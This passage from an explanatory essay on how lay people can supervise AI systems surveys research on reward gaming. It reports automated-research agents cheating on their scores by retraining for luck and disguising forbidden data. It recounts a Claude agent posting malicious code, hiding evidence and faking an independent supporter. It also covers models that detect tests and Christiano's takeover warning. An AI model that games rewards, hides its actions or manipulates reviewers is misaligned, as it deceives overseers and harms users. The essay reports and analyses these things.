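Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became quicker and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the researchers had trained the prover to satisfy a small model rather than a person. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, but they were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and a company competing on accuracy might not want to accept it.

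The method has two limits that matter for lay principals. First, the researchers needed the right answers to reward the prover and train the verifier, and nobody has a verified answer to whether a new booking page is secure. Second, training became unstable when the verifier was too weak. It worked when the verifier had around a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not at a ten-thousandth. Better settings might have fixed this, though the researchers suspect that some judges are too limited to check the work. Their human judges could all do school arithmetic, but the aunt might not understand even a very clear page of router settings.

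### Automated researchers and failures that can be measured

If developers can measure a failure, they may not need people to rate the answers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

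Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers used three to five different tests for each failure to keep the agents from learning a single cue, since several tests are harder to satisfy by accident than one. A method scored zero unless it improved on every test. When the researchers let agents work on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to the others.

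Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best results beat theirs on all seven failures they worked on. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not see their scores and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by chance.

A second model searched the records and found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, and one described this as "just a lottery". Others disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but the researchers point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

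The safeguards could also miss damage to a model's general abilities. The researchers tested these abilities in three ways and rejected any method that clearly damaged them. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten chosen methods, and by about 10 to 12 points under five of them. All ten still passed, because the test had so few questions that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points was certain to count as damage.

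All of this depends on having a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. They also acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors. An earlier experiment at Anthropic came closer to the lay principal's problem. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and on a set of chat data the resulting model nearly matched one trained on the right answers. But the agents could tell which of their ideas worked only because the researchers had those answers and could calculate a score.

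### Christiano's warning and a more hopeful view

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano worries that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

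His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code to a public software project to complete a task, and one of the project's maintainers stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request. An apparently independent opinion is one of the cues that people without time or expertise rely on most, and the agent faked it. One incident does not show how common such behavior is, or that training on people's ratings caused it.

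Christiano also doubts that tests will reveal the problem. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. A model may therefore score well only because it recognizes the test.

Anthropic is more hopeful about the work on automated researchers and considers the results an early sign that AI could soon take over much of the training that makes models safer. In one trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its safety training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This partly answers Christiano's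 point, as long as they can measure that awareness.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano accepted that better graders and fixes for flawed rewards will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Much depends on whether progress on failures that people can measure carries over to failures they cannot measure. The results on unseen tests in Chen and colleagues' study are somewhat encouraging, but someone was able to write those tests, so they too covered failures that people can measure.

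### A helper who performs expertise

People also learn to give the impression of good work, as some of the helpers in Poole and colleagues' interviews did. If the aunt is always impressed when her nephew sounds sure of himself, he may sound surer next year. In that sense she trains him, by rewarding the same cues a lay rater would reward in a model.

The nephew is under much weaker pressure, though. If he fixes something every week for ten years, he gets about 500 reactions, most of which he forgets. Llama 2-Chat, a language model released in 2023, learned from more than 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen and colleagues. Training can also produce tricks that nobody would think of. A nephew who wanted to bluff would have to come up with the idea, whereas the coding model in Wen and colleagues' experiment came to write tangled programs because they happened to earn the reward.

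He also has reasons to resist. He is fond of his aunt and would be ashamed if someone broke into her network, so he may admit to being unsure even though it makes him look less clever. A model has no such relationship with the person it is helping. Developers can train it to admit uncertainty, but relying on ratings from people who prefer a confident answer will discourage it from doing so.

The nephew's bad habits affect a few households, but a thousand shop owners who rely on the same coding agent may all have the same hidden flaw. A shared model can also be fixed faster. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, far less time than it would take to correct a thousand nephews. But OpenAI acted because the flattery had become obvious within a weekend. If the update had instead taught the model to write booking pages that looked fine but leaked addresses,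 users would probably have kept giving it a thumbs-up.
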